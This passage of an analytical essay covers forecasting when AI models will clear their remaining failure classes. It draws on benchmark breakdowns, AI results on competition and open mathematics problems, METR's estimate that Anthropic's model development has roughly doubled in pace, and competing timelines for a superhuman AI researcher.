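and every class has the scale $1/g$. The forecaster can now estimate $g$ from the classes that are moving and apply it to one that isn't. This requires a value of $b_k$ that doesn't come from model results.

Human working time is one possible basis for forecasting when a class of failures will be fixed. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, they should be able to complete tasks eight times as long one year later. An estimate of task length that is off by a factor of four would shift the forecast by eight months. The forecast could be further off if the class is hard for models for reasons unrelated to length.

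Extrapolating the total score is good enough to forecast the total over the next few months, as long as no large class is close to its ceiling. For a class that has started to improve, extrapolating its own curve is more accurate. Of the three methods, only modeling a common ability gives a date for a class still at zero, and the accuracy of that date depends on the difficulty estimate.

### What splitting costs

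The trend for a single class is noisy. On SWE-bench Verified, the rise in log-odds on one-to-four-hour tasks from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Claude Opus 4.5 could have been anything from 0.3 to 2.5. At those rates, going from 40% to 90% would take between one and nine more steps of the same size, and Claude Opus 5 did it in one.

When a model scores zero on a class of items, the score gives only a minimum time until the class reaches its midpoint. If the model fails all 50 hard items, its true success rate is probably below 6%. Assuming the usual scale of 0.4 years, the midpoint is then at least 1.1 years away, but it could be two or twenty. If the class has only three items and the model fails them all, the true rate could be as high as 63%, and the midpoint may already have passed.

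Splitting a score into error classes also creates more chances to mistake noise for a real pattern. A forecaster who tests 20 classes for unusually slow progress, each at the usual 5% level, should expect one to look stuck by chance.

### Competition mathematics in 2025

Epoch AI broke down three 2025 mathematics contests by difficulty: AIME, the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) and the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). It put the problems on one scale using a mathematics school's contest ratings and, for the two olympiads, a US team coach's ratings of individual problems. The difficulty levels therefore don't depend on which problems models solved.

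| Level | Problems | Best results |
|---|---|---|
| 2–5 | AIME questions 1–13 | Above 95% at every level |
| 6 | AIME questions 14–15 | 69% (GPT-5) |
| 7 | Easier olympiad problems | Above 67% (GPT-5); experimental models solved all three from the IMO |
| 8 | Harder olympiad problems | Experimental models solved both from the IMO; Grok 4 Heavy solved both from the USAMO |
| 9 | Hardest olympiad problems | None solved |

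The failures at level 6 and level 9 are of different kinds. GPT-5 solved each of the four level-6 problems in at least one of four attempts, so it could solve them, but not consistently. Because four problems is a small sample, Epoch AI also looked at 15 problems of similar difficulty from a student-run contest. GPT-5 averaged 78% on those and solved 14 of them at least once.

No model had solved either of the two level-9 problems from 2025. One model had earned half a point out of seven on a level-9 problem, which Epoch AI did not consider meaningful progress. Epoch AI also gave the public version of Google's Deep Think a level-9 problem from the 2024 IMO ten times, and it failed each time. Deep Think also failed ten times on a level-8 problem from 2024, so models were less reliable at level 8 than the 2025 results suggest.

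From these results, a forecaster could reasonably have expected level-6 scores to approach the maximum soon, since a model that sometimes solves a problem is already partway to solving it reliably. Level-9 scores showed no trend, and Epoch AI noted that reading much into the zeros means assuming that three problems are typical of their level. The total score would have been even less informative, because the two level-9 problems from 2025 are under 5% of the 42 problems in the contests. The score did not include unsolved research problems.

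### What happened next in mathematics

Few people expected the contest results to carry over to research. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that models solved five of the six IMO problems in July 2025, but that these were puzzles with known answers rather than open questions. In an early 2026 interview with Epoch AI, the mathematician Daniel Litt argued that AI's mathematical abilities could stay uneven for a long time.

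The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who runs a website collecting the problems that Paul Erdős left behind, similarly hoped that modern techniques would clear up many of the obscure ones and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems" (Quanta Magazine, 2026). If AI could solve only the neglected problems on such lists, progress would slow once only that core was left.

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that leading models struggled with arithmetic three years earlier and nearly matched the best high school students in 2025.

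On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the problems are fully solved and another 27% are solved in special cases. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model fully solved about 6% of them and made progress on 9%. The average result took about three hours of ordinary computing. The model therefore failed on the other 91% with fairly little computing, and would probably solve some of them with more attempts.

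The more prominent problems were not harder for the model. The results include 90 (18%) of the 500 open problems that AI models had ranked as the most important in mathematics, twice the rate for all the problems OpenAI posed. Extra effort may explain some of the difference, because at least one of the biggest results did not come from the standard procedure.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed, 32 were resolved within six months. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a year was four. Frequent mention is a measure of interest and not of difficulty, but a problem that many people know about has usually survived many attempts.

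AI progress does not seem to come mainly from counterexamples, an easy kind of result in which one case is enough to disprove a general statement. If it did, it would be weak evidence of progress on other kinds of problems. Counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI results among the top 300 problems in djbinder's count, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. Leech and colleagues find nearly the same share, 21%, in OpenAI's release.

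By scoring partial progress, a forecaster can find a trend in a class where no problem has been solved yet. The Riemann hypothesis is an example. It states that certain zeros of a function linked to the prime numbers all lie on the center line of a strip. One of OpenAI's October papers ruled them out of a quarter of the strip, whereas earlier work had ruled them out of only a narrowing sliver. On November 20, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models proved the whole hypothesis. A score for partial progress would have risen sharply in October, while a list of solved and unsolved problems would have stayed the same. Partial credit isn't always a useful signal, as the half point at level 9 shows, so an evaluator has to decide in advance what counts as a real step.

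### The case for a slow remainder

The remaining failures could be slow to disappear because real work has a long tail of rare and difficult cases. Suppose models fail 10% of tasks, and each doubling of their horizon removes only a fifth of the failures because the rest are spread over increasingly long and unusual tasks. With three doublings a year, the failure rate roughly halves each year, and models take nearly seven years to reach 99.9% reliability. If the same 10% belonged to one class with a scale of 0.4 years, they would take less than two. The failure rate up to the present can be the same in both cases.

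Software security offers some evidence of such a lag. A METR note from August, *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), looked at databases of security flaws, which have grown faster since AI began finding flaws. Growth generally sped up less for more severe flaws. Databases of flaws that attackers have exploited grew much more slowly than databases of known flaws. However, severity measures the damage a flaw can do, not how hard it is to find, and the number of exploited flaws also depends on what attackers choose to do.

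The other argument concerns tasks without clear grading. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a good score, has driven much of the recent progress in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the result. It is harder to use when success is poorly defined or takes years to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. According to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review, the central question is how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to other work. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on the open-ended tasks in METR's November update.

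If little carries over from programming to judgment tasks, the midpoint for judgment tasks has no fixed relation to the midpoints for programming, so programming data can't be used to estimate it. The results in mathematics don't refute this argument, because proofs are among the easiest kinds of work to check. But they are strong evidence against the idea that difficulty alone prevents AI from solving a class of problems.

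### The case for a general ability

The opposing view is that hard items lag only because they are hard, and that the same improvement that solved the easier ones will solve them later, as item response theory predicts. Any class of items that starts far from its midpoint would show a long run of zeros and then a quick rise, so on this view the zeros at level 9 were not evidence of a barrier.

The record in checkable fields fits this view well. Scores on the hard tasks in SWE-bench Verified caught up with scores on the easier ones, and in mathematics, AI moved from school contests to famous open problems in little more than a year. METR's ratings of AI-designed evaluations show some progress on judgment tasks too.

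Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, adds a reason why even separate abilities could improve together. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he expects AI to take over the whole process of AI research, probably in 2027. Progress would then speed up, and remaining weaknesses, such as the large amount of data that models need to learn, would "melt away relatively quickly". On this account, better programming and research skills would help with a stuck class of failures indirectly, by producing better methods for training everything else.

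This argument assumes that checkable skills can automate AI research. If research needs a lot of judgment, then automating it depends partly on one of the slow classes it is supposed to speed up.

### A doubled pace on well-specified tasks

The best evidence on whether AI already speeds up its own development is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026. METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen people and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

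Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. With models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggests that this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 or 3.

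Public models alone make a weaker case. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that their results could reflect a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the pace otherwise unchanged, but says that the internal models rule this out. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

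The index serves as the common ability in the third forecasting method, so its growth rate corresponds to $g$. In the worked example, suppose $g$ doubles at year 2. A hard class that would have reached its midpoint at year 4 then reaches it at year 3, and one that would have reached it at year 10 reaches it at year 6. But this speedup applies only to classes that improve with the index. METR limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks. If the hard class consists of judgment tasks that improve independently of the index, its midpoint stays at year 10. The index can't show whether these tasks improve with it, because the benchmarks behind it mostly have clear answers.

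METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and acceleration caused by AI could compound. If the pace in the example doubled every year from year 2 onward, the midpoint would arrive a little after year 4 instead of in year 10. Cotra (2026) does this calculation for actual AI progress in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* and finds that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. A small difference in how the pace changes therefore matters more to the forecast than almost anything a forecaster could learn about the hard class today.

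This kind of change has already made forecasts based on totals inaccurate. In January 2026, Cotra extended METR's trend to a time horizon of under 20 hours by the end of the year, and raised her median to 24 hours in case the trend had sped up. Her 80th percentile was 40 hours. By November, GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks about a working week long on METR's new suite. The forum post *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, put the doubling time at 3.5 months and predicted that it would lengthen in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer expand reinforcement learning so quickly. By November the doubling time had hardly changed. Splitting the score by difficulty would not have prevented these errors, because the pace changed for many classes at once.

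### How forecasters treat the rest

The AI Futures Project no longer relies on the time horizon alone. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) names two weaknesses of that method. Nobody knows what horizon would allow a company to do without human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree strongly about how much the trend will accelerate, and the forecast depends heavily on that.

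Some forecasters prefer to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. They estimate how long uplift minus one takes to double. For example, if programmers are 1.5 times as fast with AI, two doublings would make them three times as fast. Because uplift covers the whole job, work that AI can't do lowers it. The forecast therefore reflects the types of error that are being fixed slowly, even though none of them is measured.

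METR's assessment changed the forecasts of Lifland, Halstead and colleagues within three months. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they calculate that AI now speeds up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive August forecast gave less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. Using several methods, they now estimate a date for a "superhuman AI researcher", which they define roughly as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than go without AI.

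| What the method extends | Date |
|---|---|
| Research taste, at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Software uplift per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| The group's full model, fitted to the speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

Research taste is the ability to choose good questions and experiments, so it belongs with the judgment tasks. Giving it its own trend is better than assuming it follows from benchmark scores, but the trend isn't based on a large set of graded tasks. In the typical run of the full model, AI's research taste already equals a median researcher's in September 2026. The poor results of METR's November test of AI-designed evaluations fit badly with this. Designing evaluations is only one kind of research, but it is among the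 few for which results exist.

The agreement between the dates is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the methods share several inputs, including reports from Anthropic's own staff. A slowdown across all of the company's research would make all the dates too early. The full model gives a later date when Lifland and colleagues also require it to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May. All the forecasters still think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

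Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a much longer wait for the last classes of work. In his conversation with Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast, he gives a 10–20% chance that better AI will set off a long feedback loop in AI research within three years. The loop would have to run on a fixed amount of computing power and a roughly fixed amount of real data, and Erdil doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence that it could. Kokotajlo puts the probability above 50%.

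Erdil expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. But his median date for full automation is 2040. In the terms of the worked example, his first midpoints are very close and his last ones come more than a decade later. Kokotajlo's midpoints are close together because he expects progress in research to bring the late ones forward. Two forecasters could therefore agree on every benchmark score for the next year and still differ by more than ten years on when the last failures will go away.
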